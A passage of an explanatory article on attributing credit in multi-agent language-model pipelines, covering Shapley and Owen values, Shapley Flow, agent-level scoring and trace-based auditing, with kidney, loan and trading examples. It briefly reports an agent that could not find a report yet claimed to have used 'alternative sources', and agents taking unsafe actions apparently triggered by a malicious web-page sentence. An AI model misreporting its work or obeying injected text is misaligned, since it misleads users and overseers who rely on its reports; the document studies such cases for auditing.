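Game theorists call the result the Owen value, which is a Shapley value for players in groups fixed in advance. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it averages only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. In the kidney example, this excludes the two of the six orders in which the drug arrives between the laboratory findings. In the remaining four, the drug changes the output twice and each finding changes it once, so the drug gets 1/2 and each finding gets 1/4.

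One can also calculate the Owen value in two steps, first finding each group's Shapley value and then each member's contribution to it. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this form to divide an event's score among its features, so that the features' shares always add up to the score. The rescale rule does much the same with messages. The two methods agree exactly if each factor goes to only one agent and each message has only two possible values, one for the actual case and one for the baseline.

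The scores therefore depend on how the pipeline divides the work among its agents. If the laboratory agent forwarded its two findings separately and the final agent combined them, every patient would get the same recommendation as before, but the stage-by-stage scores would change to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Similarly, a bank could make an awkward factor look less important by moving it to another agent, without changing any loan decisions.

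There is also a good argument for grouping. Suppose the laboratory adds a third test that can also produce the kidney message by itself, and its result is abnormal too. In a full re-run, the drug's score rises from 2/3 to 3/4, although the new test adds nothing to the case against the drug. With grouping, the drug stays at 1/2 and the three findings share the other half. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value when several signals belong to the same channel of evidence, and illustrates it with fraud detection. In a pipeline, grouping makes sense if the agents correspond to real bodies of evidence, but less sense if a developer split the work among them for convenience.

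When messages can take many values, the rescale rule can also differ from the Owen value. For example, a bank might approve applicants with a credit score of at least 700. The baseline applicant has 699 and the actual applicant has 700, with 21 points gained from a long credit history and 20 lost through a missed payment. The one-point difference turns a refusal into an approval, so the credit score gets an attribution of 1. The rule then gives the credit history $21/1 = 21$ and the missed payment $-20$. These add up to 1, but no factor can change the decision by more than 1. A full re-run gives the credit history 1 and the missed payment 0, because the long history is enough for approval with or without the missed payment. Averaging over many baseline applicants reduces such extremes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is biased as an estimate of Shapley values, and prefer exact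 methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions where these are feasible.

### Scoring the arrows instead

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) keeps the scores for intermediate steps but prevents a model's internal structure from changing the scores of its inputs. It uses a causal graph, which shows how the inputs affect one another and the output, and scores the graph's arrows instead of its nodes. When an arrow is removed, the node it points to continues to use the baseline value of the node it comes from.

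The calculation starts with every point at its baseline value. It follows one arrow after another, updating each point on the way, until it reaches the output. If the output changes, every arrow on that path gets credit for the change. The calculation then returns to the last fork and takes the next arrow. Each arrow's final score is its average credit over all possible orders of taking the arrows at each fork.

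Any line that cuts the graph between the inputs and the output crosses a set of arrows, and their scores must add up to the total change in the output. An arrow must also have the same score in every cut that crosses it, a condition that Wang and colleagues call boundary consistency. These conditions, together with two carried over from the Shapley value, allow only one set of scores. They also mean that adding detail to a later part of the graph cannot change the scores of earlier arrows.

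If the three factors in the kidney pipeline are treated as separate starting points, Shapley Flow gives the arrows from creatinine, urine output and the drug 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same as a full re-run. The kidney message gets 1/3 and the drug message 2/3, whereas the rescale rule gave them 1/2 each. If the graph also has an arrow from kidney disease, as a common cause, to each laboratory finding, Shapley Flow groups the two findings again and gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because it yields the Owen value when the causes branch out like a tree. The grouping then depends on how the findings arise in the patient, so a developer cannot change it by reorganising the agents.

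Scoring arrows also helps when a factor reaches the output by two routes, as the risk score does in the money-laundering pipeline, because each route gets its own score.

Wang and colleagues checked the method on linear models, where the correct direct and indirect effects are easy to calculate, and it made no errors. They also applied it to a model that predicts survival from the health data of 9,932 people. For one person, a method based on correlations suggested that being older was protective. Shapley Flow showed that age raised the predicted risk, both directly and through blood pressure. The researchers drew the causal graph for this example themselves and call it an oversimplification.

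Developers of a pipeline with fixed wiring have an advantage here because they know the graph, at least from the inputs onwards. But Shapley Flow requires measuring the final output after each change, so somebody must again be able to run the whole pipeline. This loses the main benefit of the rescale rule, that each owner can work alone.

### When the agents write prose

The rescale rule divides by $m_j - m'_j$, which is undefined when the messages are paragraphs of text. The rule works in the kidney example because the agents write fixed phrases that are either present or absent. A real laboratory agent might write that creatinine is 240 µmol/L, that kidney injury is likely, and that dehydration could explain the result. The next agent's response could depend on the number, the word "likely" or the mention of dehydration. Reducing the message to "kidney impaired: yes" would lose all three.

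Turning the message into numbers with an embedding does not solve the problem, because the next agent reads words, and usually no edit to the text changes only one of the embedding's numbers.

Agents could instead include their attribution scores in their messages, for example that creatinine accounts for half of the kidney finding. This doesn't ensure that the next agent uses the finding in those proportions. In a study of kidney injury, a language model repeated supplied attributions in its explanation, and the next agent might do the same while basing its recommendation on something else.

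Very little work from 2025 and 2026 tries to combine attributions across separate language-model agents. The closest attempts trace influence within a single model's output. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present CAGE, a method for models that write out intermediate steps before answering. CAGE measures how strongly each sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier sentence. It sets negative values to zero, scales the rest so they add up to 1 for each sentence, and multiplies the weights along each path from the answer back to the prompt. If an answer depends entirely on one intermediate sentence, and that sentence depends equally on two facts in the prompt, each fact gets 1/2.

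The researchers tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with methods that consider only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. In arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, CAGE spread its scores more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. It also did better in every test that removed high-scoring sentences, by 11% to 16% on average. Following influence through written intermediate steps can work, at least when one model writes all the steps and the tester can see its output probabilities.

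These simplifications would cause problems in a recommendation pipeline. A normal kidney result is a reason to continue the drug, so a method that sets negative values to zero would leave it out of an explanation for stopping. But Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative values made the results much worse, because positive and negative effects cancelled out along the paths or grew out of proportion, as in the 700-point loan example. Scaling the weights to 1 also gives the earlier text full credit for a sentence that comes mostly from the model's training. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates causal links between the steps of a model's reasoning and reports more faithful attributions than alternative methods on four reasoning models, but it too studies one model at a time.

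*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) traces content from one agent to another. A language model reads the record of a run and identifies which earlier statements each later statement came from. The method turns these links into logical rules about which agents a conclusion needed, then calculates Shapley values from the rules without running any agent again. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, it needed 85.7% fewer model calls than running every combination of agents, and its rankings agreed well with those from the full calculation (a rank correlation of 0.81).

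The method scores agents, but one could apply the same idea to input factors. In the kidney example, the rule would be "the drug, and either creatinine or urine output", which gives the drug 2/3 and the two laboratory findings 1/6 each. This matches a full re-run because the method combines the logic of all the stages before it calculates any scores. However, it is difficult to get the rule right from a single run. If the laboratory agent writes "kidney impaired, given high creatinine and low urine output", a reader cannot tell from the message whether one finding would have been enough. A judge model that assumes the agent needed both would give all three factors 1/3. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that a single set of links is correct, although different judge models led to similar scores in their experiments.

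Errors can also build up from stage to stage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that in some pipelines with $k$ stages, any attribution method has an expected error of at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate at each stage. With four stages and a 5% error rate, this minimum is about 19%. The proof uses a pipeline designed to defeat attribution, in which claims from a model's training look exactly like claims from retrieved documents, so the figure is a worst case. Evidence about some stages may also be missing. For example, the logs of the eight-agent system in *Asking Questions the Right Way* provide evidence about only three of the agents.

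The rescale rule can still help in pipelines that use language models only at the end. For example, one company's credit model and another's fraud model might send numerical scores to a language-model agent that recommends a loan decision. The bank can re-run that agent with different combinations of actual and baseline scores, estimate the probability of approval each time, and use the results to calculate an attribution for each score. The company that produced the score can then divide this attribution among its model's inputs. The bank has to repeat only the last stage, and neither company has to reveal its model.

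## Dividing credit among the agents

In the lending example, the bank works out how much each company's score counted before anyone looks at the facts behind it. For some purposes, this first step is enough. A developer who finds that one agent drives most recommendations can read its prompt, test it separately or give it a different language model. Developers can repair or replace an agent, unlike an input such as a patient's creatinine level, which is a fact about the case.

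Agents are also convenient to score because there are few of them. Seven agents form only 128 coalitions. The designer has already separated the agents, so nobody has to decide whether to cut a document into sentences or paragraphs. Each agent also often holds its own source of information. If only the laboratory agent reads the blood tests, its score is a reasonable guide to how much the blood tests mattered as a whole. (Failure attribution, for which Zhang and colleagues collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems, also looks for a responsible agent, but only in runs that went wrong.)

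The difficulty is getting from an agent's share to the factors that the agent read.

### Three agents and no explained inputs

In the kidney pipeline, credit is divided among the agents using the same calculation and value function as for input factors, but the players are now the laboratory agent, the pharmacy agent and the final agent. An agent that is switched off sends no message, and without the final agent there is no recommendation.

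The pipeline needs all three agents. Removing any one takes the value from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. The Shapley value averages each agent's contribution over the six orders in which the agents can be added. The recommendation appears only when the last agent is added, and each agent is last in two of those orders, so each gets 1/3.

These scores don't show how much each input contributed. A patient with high creatinine and normal urine output would get the same agent scores as one with normal creatinine and low urine output. Either patient would learn only that the laboratory results, the drug list and the final agent all played a part.

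One could divide each agent's third among the factors it read, giving creatinine and urine output 1/6 each and the drug 1/3. The final agent read only messages, so its third would stay with it. If the final agent is kept switched on throughout, the other two agents get 1/2 each, and no credit stays with the final agent. Dividing their shares then gives creatinine and urine output 1/4 each and the drug 1/2, the same as passing attributions back stage by stage.

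This works only because switching off the laboratory agent has the same effect here as a report of healthy kidneys. In a real pipeline, the final agent might recommend stopping a risky drug whenever the kidney report is missing. Switching off the laboratory agent would then leave the advice unchanged, so leave-one-out would give that agent a score of zero, even though normal laboratory results would have reversed the advice. The agent's score measures the effect of removing its report, while the score for creatinine measures the effect of replacing a high value with a normal one.

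Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a theoretical framework that turns an evaluation of the whole system into credit for each agent, and then into training signals for individual messages. Even a score for a message does not show which inputs produced the message.

### An audit system with an explanation for every part

*Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, by Slany, Amling and colleagues, describes a financial audit system designed so that every agent could explain its own output, and reports that this was not enough to solve the problem.

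The case study uses public data on American companies in place of confidential audit data. Two of the agents are random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. One predicts a company's relative stock return for the year from economic indicators such as GDP, unemployment and consumer prices. The other does the same for the company's sector. Both also output an importance score for each indicator. In one example, the company model gives GDP a score of 0.22 and unemployment 0.21, while the sector model gives unemployment 0.55.

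Another agent stores the predictions and importances in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. GPT-4o-mini's only role is to retrieve the stored results and write them up as a comparison for the auditor.

The auditor can look up what drove each forest's prediction, but cannot tell how much each forest contributed to the written comparison. Slany and colleagues use the term "explanation paradox" for a system that remains opaque overall even though each of its parts has an explanation. If the text overstates or understates what one agent found, the auditor may plan the whole examination around the wrong risks.

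The method is a form of leave-one-out. The system removes one agent's results from the retrieved data, has the language model write the text again, and uses embeddings to measure how similar the new text is to the original. The agent's importance is 1 minus the similarity. If removing an agent's results reduces the similarity to 0.1, the agent scores 0.9.

The paper's formula for importance, $1-h$, does not match this description. The paper calls $h$ a cosine distance. Identical texts have a distance of 0, so an agent whose removal changed nothing would score 1. But the worked example gives the unaltered context a score of 0, which is only possible if $h$ is a similarity. The formula also compares the retrieved data before and after the removal, when it should compare the texts written from that data. Taken literally, it would give the same scores whatever the language model wrote. The description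 and the example agree, so the mistake is probably in the notation.

The worked example is a literature search in which three agents supply a researcher's name, a publication and a subject area, which score 0.05, 0.40 and 0.23 respectively. When the publication was removed, the language model's output credited the researcher with "innovative approaches to auditing practices", which the remaining data do not mention. Part of the publication's score therefore comes from this made-up claim.

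For the main test, Slany and colleagues took the 100 companies with the highest relative returns in 2016 and set five tasks for each. Three asked the model to compare the company and sector explanations, either weighting them equally, focusing on the company or focusing on the sector. The other two each asked it to interpret only one of the explanations. Removing results that were relevant to the task raised the scores, as it should. However, the sector agent generally scored lower than the company agent, and the scores only partly reflected the instructions about which to focus on.

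The scores were also not strictly additive: removing both agents' results did not have the same effect as the two separate removals added together. This is normal for leave-one-out, whose scores add up to 3 in the kidney pipeline. Shapley values would have solved the problem without any extra runs, because the experiment already covered all four combinations of the two agents. If removing the company results gives a score of $a$, removing the sector results gives $b$ and removing both gives $c$, the Shapley values are

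$$\phi_{\text{company}} = \tfrac12(a+c-b), \qquad \phi_{\text{sector}} = \tfrac12(b+c-a).$$

These always add up to $c$. For example, if the scores were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the company agent would get 0.25 and the sector agent 0.15.

Slany and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They did not compare their measure with any other, and they note that the language model's output can vary between runs. Their system has an advantage over most pipelines because each forest provides the importance of its inputs. But multiplying an indicator's importance by the agent's score would be wrong, because the importance applies to the forest's prediction and the score applies to the text. For example, a forest might rely mostly on unemployment while the language model writes only about GDP.

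### Fewer runs for agents in layers

With more agents, the number of runs becomes a problem again, but the structure of the pipeline can reduce that number. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for seven agents that trade stocks. Three analysts read the news, price data and company accounts. Three outlook agents see only the analysts' reports and use them to write an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral view. A trader reads these views and decides what to do.

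DAG-Shapley (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, one without loops) first skips every coalition that cannot produce a trading decision. To produce one, a coalition needs the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent to connect them. The three analysts can form seven non-empty groups, and so can the three outlook agents, which leaves $7 \times 7 = 49$ of the 128 coalitions.

The method then stores each agent's output and reuses it. If two coalitions contain the same analysts, the optimistic agent receives the same reports in both and needs to run only once. The three analysts run once each, the three outlook agents run seven times each, once per group of analysts, and the trader runs 49 times, for a total of $3 + 21 + 49 = 73$ calls to a language model. Rerunning the agents in all 128 coalitions would take 448 calls, and skipping coalitions without reusing outputs would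 take 217.

Reusing outputs also works when the players are input factors. In the kidney example, running three agents on eight coalitions of factors would take 24 runs without reuse. Ten are enough, because the laboratory agent receives only four different combinations of findings, the pharmacy agent two versions of the drug list, and the final agent four combinations of messages.

DAG-Shapley gives the ordinary Shapley value when agents always give the same output for the same input and every skipped coalition has a value of zero. To meet the first condition, Xia and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to 0. This makes outputs more repeatable but doesn't guarantee identical ones.

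Assigning zero to the skipped coalitions is partly a convention. *HiveMind* uses the Sharpe ratio as its value function, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A coalition that never trades has no variation in its returns, so its ratio is undefined. In other pipelines, zero may be wrong. If a loan pipeline refuses every application with a missing report, and we want to explain a refusal, the skipped coalitions have a value of 1. The method can still skip those runs, but it has to use the correct value in the calculation.

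Xia and colleagues report that DAG-Shapley matched the full calculation in every scenario they evaluated. The two would have to match if the full calculation also gave the skipped coalitions a value of zero.

The scores measure how much each agent adds to trading performance, not why the system recommended a particular purchase. They may also be noisy, since the system recalculates them every five trading days. *HiveMind* uses them to find the weakest agent and improve its prompt. In tests on four technology stocks, in both a rising and a falling market, this always produced higher returns than leaving the prompts alone. But *HiveMind* did not test improving the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the returns do not show that the Shapley values picked the right one.

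### Credit from a single run

Jiang and colleagues trace content from one agent to another without any re-runs, and call the resulting score the Semantic Shapley Value. The tracing starts with a marking scheme that identifies which statements in the final output earn points. As the method works backward from those statements, a language model labels each statement as new, preserved from an earlier message, or transformed from earlier statements. This produces a graph of meanings in which every link belongs to an agent.

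For each statement that earns points, the method lists the groups of agents that were enough to support it. It discards any group that contains a smaller sufficient group. Suppose one agent finds a piece of evidence, another rewords it, and a third writes the answer from the original evidence. The agent that reworded the evidence gets no credit, because the other two were enough.

The remaining groups become a formula. Let $x_i$ be 1 if player $i$ takes part and 0 otherwise. For the input factors in the kidney example, the rule "the drug, and either creatinine or urine output" becomes

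$$f = x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3.$$

The last term prevents double counting when both kidney findings are present. Each term's coefficient is then divided equally among the players in it. Creatinine gets $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$, and the drug gets $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$, as in a full re-run. In general, if $c_T$ is the coefficient of the term for group $T$, the score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

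For the three kidney agents, the formula has only one term, the product of all three, so each agent gets 1/3.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their score equals the ordinary Shapley value under certain conditions. Whether the output earns its points must depend only on which agents take part, the record must show all the relevant support, and the result must not be affected by the agents' order or by one message masking another. Pipelines can easily break these conditions. The kidney pipeline does so when the laboratory agent's message doesn't make clear whether one finding would have been enough.

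The main experiment met the conditions by design. Three agents worked independently on separate parts of a medical question, and the system combined their answers. Over 50 cases, the average error against exact Shapley values was 6.6 for the new method, 15.1 for leave-one-out and 12.9 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. Since the new method should in theory match the exact values here, its remaining error must come from how the language models read the record or marked the answers. Jiang and colleagues found that the method sometimes missed cases where either of two agents could have earned the point, the same difficulty as with the two kidney findings.

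They also checked 160 of the links by removing the supporting statements from an agent's context and running that agent again. In 149 cases, the statement that supposedly depended on the removed statements usually disappeared. Rewording the context without removing anything did not have this effect. The links that the method finds are therefore mostly real, but this test cannot show how many links the method misses.

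Different language models produced quite different graphs from the same records. Jiang and colleagues compared four models with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 runs. The agent rankings were similar, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, but the links overlapped by only 6% to 10% for three of the models and 55% for the fourth. The models may divide the same reasoning into different steps, which makes little difference to the agent rankings as long as the steps belong to the same agent. It would matter much more for input factors, because their scores depend on the individual links.

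An agent with a low score can also be dangerous, so a low score is not a good reason to leave it unchecked. In further tests, the researchers inserted false statements into agents' outputs and measured the damage. When the errors were moderate or severe, agents with higher scores generally caused more damage (an average rank correlation of 0.87). But some agents that contributed little content had enough control over the workflow to make the whole system fail.

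### Removing, replacing or improving an agent

An agent's score depends on what the test does to the agent. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four tests: removing the agent, asking a language model to predict what would happen without it, replacing the agent's language model with another, and improving its prompt.

They used four sets of tasks, covering crafting in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a document collection (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each system had four or five specialised agents based on GPT-5.4. The agents either worked independently, or they shared their findings with each other, reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or did both. The scores are averages over 100 tasks, so they describe an agent's usual importance rather than its part in one output.

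In every system with an orchestrator, removing it did more harm than removing any other agent, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34 on a scale where 1 is the difference between complete failure and complete success. Replacing its language model, GPT-5.4, with the smaller open model GPT-OSS-120B had almost no effect (−0.04 to +0.03), so the systems needed an orchestrator but it could run on a smaller model.

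The programming systems show a similar contrast. Only the coder agent could edit the program. In systems without an orchestrator, removing the coder had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64. Improving its prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

This is a problem for *HiveMind*, which uses removal scores to decide which agent's prompt to improve. Lu and colleagues tested that strategy against one that measures the effect of an improved prompt directly. When the systems improved only one agent, average success was 44.2% with *HiveMind*'s strategy and 48.0% with direct measurement by leave-one-out.

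Asking a language model to predict the effect of removing agents was much cheaper than removing them, but unreliable. On PlanCraft, evaluating all coalitions cost about $27 with predictions and $705 with real removals. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the system failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and asking the model to criticise and revise its prediction did not help.

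Scores from real removals can help developers decide which agent to drop. On WorkBench, Lu and colleagues removed the agent whose absence did the least harm and tested the remaining team on new tasks. Success rose by 3.5 percentage points, and the smaller team processed 26.5% less text. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, removing even one agent reduced success.

### When leave-one-out is enough

Lu and colleagues found that the choice of coalitions mattered less than the choice of intervention. They compared leave-one-out with the Shapley value, the Owen value and the Myerson value, a variant that takes account of which agents can communicate. Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 when the researchers removed agents, and roughly 0.65 when they replaced language models. Acting on either ranking led to almost the same performance, but Shapley used 2.2 to 11.9 times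 as much text as leave-one-out.

Much of the agreement between the two rankings comes from essential agents, because an agent the pipeline cannot work without ranks first in both. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

*Agent That Matters*, a 2026 workshop paper, found the same pattern in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company. The system fails without its product manager, which the paper calls a "veto player", while the quality-assurance engineer contributed almost nothing or did harm. The paper concludes that leave-one-out is a reliable substitute for Shapley values in hierarchical systems. The two papers have nearly identical titles and very similar methods and conclusions, so it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence. Their results do differ on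 simulated removal, which took more text than real removal in MetaGPT but much less in the systems that Lu and colleagues tested.

Agreement between the methods is not always informative. In a chain where every agent is essential, like the kidney pipeline, leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree perfectly because each method gives all the agents equal credit.

As with input factors, the methods give different results when agents can substitute for each other. In WorkBench, two agents had the same role, handling customer records and email. Without an orchestrator, the correlation between WorkBench's leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was only 0.50 when agents worked independently and 0.10 when they shared their findings.

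Adding a second, identical laboratory agent to the kidney pipeline shows why:

| Agent | Leave-one-out, one laboratory agent | Shapley, one laboratory agent | Leave-one-out, two laboratory agents | Shapley, two laboratory agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory agent | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Second laboratory agent | – | – | 0 | 1/12 |
| Pharmacy agent | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Final agent | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |

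Leave-one-out gives neither laboratory agent any credit, even though removing both would stop the recommendation. The Shapley value gives them some credit, but their combined share is only 1/6, compared with 1/3 for a single laboratory agent without a backup. The Owen value keeps their combined share at 1/3 when the two are treated as a group.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical system

The ranking of agents also depends on which aspect of the output the value function measures. Lu and colleagues tested this on MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system in which a primary care doctor agent assigns the case to specialist agents. The specialist agents discuss the case over several rounds while a lead physician agent summarises their views. One reviewer agent checks the result for safety and ethics, and another extracts lessons from the doctor agents' reasoning for future cases.

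The researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 in one agent at a time. They measured diagnostic accuracy on 100 examination questions and ethical reasoning on 200 others. The rankings of agents on the two measures were almost opposite. Replacing the specialists' model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement of any replacement. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.01.

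Lu and colleagues then replaced the models used by the specialists, the primary care doctor and the reviewer that extracts lessons. This raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing agents instead did not improve the ethics score, and removing three of them lowered it by 4.6 points. The specialists' role was useful, even though their original model seemed to make the ethical answers worse.

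Some of these differences are very small. On 100 questions, a change of 0.01 in accuracy is one answer, and the specialists' answers vary between runs because their temperature is 0.7. The scores also cover many patients, so an auditor who wanted to know which agents decided one patient's treatment would have to repeat the replacements on that patient's case. The auditor would still need to find out which symptoms and test results those agents had used.

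## Tracing a recommendation through the record of the run

An auditor who wants to know which test results the agents used for one patient can start by reading the trace, which holds the run's prompts, messages, tool calls, retrieved documents and outputs. If the laboratory agent wrote that creatinine was 240 µmol/L and the final agent repeated the figure, the auditor can find both passages there without running the pipeline again.

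The best argument for tracing the record is that it covers the run that affected someone. Suppose a pipeline recommends stopping a drug in 80% of runs on a patient's record, but her run was one of the 20% that recommended continuing. New runs would mostly explain a recommendation she never received. Sometimes the pipeline also can't be rerun faithfully or safely, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model, the databases may have changed, or an agent may place orders or send emails again.

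Analysing a trace also takes little computation. Trace methods work on text that already exists, so they need no pipeline runs, whereas leave-one-out needed 869 in the earlier example with ten factors. The result is a passage that an auditor can read and compare with the original document. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a review tool built on this principle. The tool arranges the records of an agent's session as a graph and links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it.

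Tracing a recommendation this way depends on what the software stored. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "harness" for the code that runs between model calls, assembling prompts, running tools and shortening the history. If a harness shortens a laboratory report before passing it on but stores only the full version, an auditor will find a result in the trace that the next agent never received.

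### Revealing the history piece by piece

Long traces contain too much text to read in full, so researchers have developed methods that rank the passages. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first scores whole pieces of the history, such as a user's message, a tool result or a retrieved memory, and then scores the sentences inside the highest-scoring pieces.

To score the pieces, the method reveals them to the language model one at a time, in their original order. After each piece it calculates how probable the model finds the action that the agent eventually took. Write $C_1, C_2, \dots$ for the pieces and $a$ for the action. Then

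$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1},$$

where $g_i$ is the gain, the score of piece $i$. If the action's probability is 2% after the instructions, 30% after a user's message and 60% after a tool result, the message has a gain of $\log 15 \approx 2.7$ and the tool result a gain of $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. The two pieces add about the same number of percentage points, but the logarithm gives more credit to the piece that made an unlikely action plausible.

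The gain is a piece's marginal contribution in one order of arrival, whereas the Shapley value averages that contribution over all orders. Suppose the final agent in the kidney example read the raw findings itself, in the order creatinine, urine output, drug. The recommendation would become probable only when the drug arrived, so the drug would get all the credit. If the drug had come first, the creatinine would get the credit instead. This is defensible because the agent did receive the findings in that order. But the order is often an arbitrary result of how a developer arranged the calls, and an auditor comparing two patients would not want their scores to differ for that reason.

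For the sentences, the method combines two measurements. Let $H$ be the history up to and including the selected piece, and $s$ a sentence in that piece. The drop is the loss of log-probability when $s$ is missing, and the hold compares $s$ alone with the whole of $H$:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s),$$
$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid H).$$

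The score is their sum. The term $\log p(a \mid H)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\phi(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s).$$

So the score compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This helps distinguish interchangeable sentences from irrelevant ones. Suppose the action has a probability of 0.8 given the full history, and the same probability given either of two equivalent sentences alone. Removing one of them doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives it a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence. With the hold included, each of the two still scores 0, but an irrelevant sentence that alone gives the action a probability of 0.1 scores $\log(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.1$.

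In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, a financial assistant for families is instructed to be extremely frugal. It advises a user to look for something cheaper than an expensive gaming laptop. The user buys the laptop anyway and reports a month later that the purchase has saved money and brought in extra income. When the user then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommends buying it. The user's report about the laptop received the highest score of all the pieces of the record. Within that report, the highest-scoring sentence was about the laptop's performance helping the user earn $800, followed by one about good tools paying for themselves.

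Nothing in this run failed, so a search for the decisive error would find nothing. A bank or a family would still want to know that one lucky purchase had outweighed the assistant's instructions. In another case, an agent could not find a report it was supposed to summarise, wrote a training manual anyway, and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The highest-scoring piece was the user's own request, which had described the report's main findings, so the scores gave a reason to doubt the agent's claim.

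However, the sentence scores leave out everything that happened after the selected piece. The user asked about the chair in a later round, so the formula scores the laptop sentences using a model input that doesn't include the question being answered.

### Finding the right piece

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of a single agent based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. They designed seven of the cases themselves and took one from a public benchmark. Five people independently marked the sentences that had most likely contributed to the action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it.

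The measure was Hit@1, the share of cases in which the top-ranked sentence is correct. The combination of drop and hold reached 0.94, compared with 0.81 for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. The exact figures, 0.9375 and 0.8125, are 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may come from as few as two pieces of text. Requiring all five people to agree also removes the sentences that are hard to judge. Above all, the test only ranks sentences inside pieces that the method had already selected, so it provides no evidence that the gain selects the right pieces, and scoring sentences cannot correct a wrong selection.

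A benchmark from Huawei tests the selection of pieces. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected more than 1,300 agent runs and labelled one earlier piece in each as the main cause of the agent's behaviour. They then compared the gain with leave-one-out:

| What the agent did | Runs | Hit@1, gain | Hit@1, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the user's task | 409 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
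| Took an unsafe action | 531 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Refused an unsafe request | 409 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The gain did better only when the agent was carrying out the user's task. In those cases, the main cause of an action is often the user's instruction, which makes the action much more probable as soon as the instruction appears. Later steps tend to repeat the instruction, so removing the original may change little, which would explain why leave-one-out did poorly. When the action is unsafe, the instruction probably still produces a large gain, although the cause may be a malicious sentence in a web page that the agent read later.

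Both methods did worse when other steps lay between the cause and the action. For ordinary tasks with at least one step in between, leave-one-out found the labelled cause in only 12% of runs and the gain in 47%. In a pipeline with several agents, at least one step will usually separate the original data from the recommendation. A language model helped produce the labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have more than one plausible explanation, so neither method could be expected to get a perfect score. These problems with the labels do not explain why the gain did so much worse than leave-one-out on the same labels.

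### Different questions about one action

An action may not have a single main cause. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while the reservation number came from the customer's first request. An auditor who asks which rule allowed the cancellation needs a different passage from one who asks where the number came from, so the method takes the auditor's question as an input, along with the history and the action.

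Qian and colleagues' method needs the acting model's probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models. Liu and colleagues instead give the stored history to small open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect.

The method turns the question into an alternative action that lacks whatever the auditor is asking about. If the question is where the reservation number came from, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. The small model reads the history and faces a choice between the actual action and the alternative. Let $J$ be the strength of its preference for the actual one, averaged over both orders of presenting the two options. The size of the gradient of $J$ then measures how sensitive this preference is to each word of the history:

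$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1,$$

where $e_i$ is the model's embedding of word $i$. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.) Some words have large gradients simply because they belong to the format of the conversation. The method therefore increases the weight of words that resemble the question, and adds up the weights within each passage:

$$w_i = a_i\, e^{R_i/\tau}, \qquad \sigma(h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|h|}} \sum_{i \in h} w_i.$$

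Here $R_i$ is the similarity between word $i$ and the question, $\tau$ controls how much that similarity counts, and $\sigma(h)$ is the score of passage $h$. Dividing by the square root of $|h|$, the number of words in the passage, keeps long passages from scoring highest by length alone.

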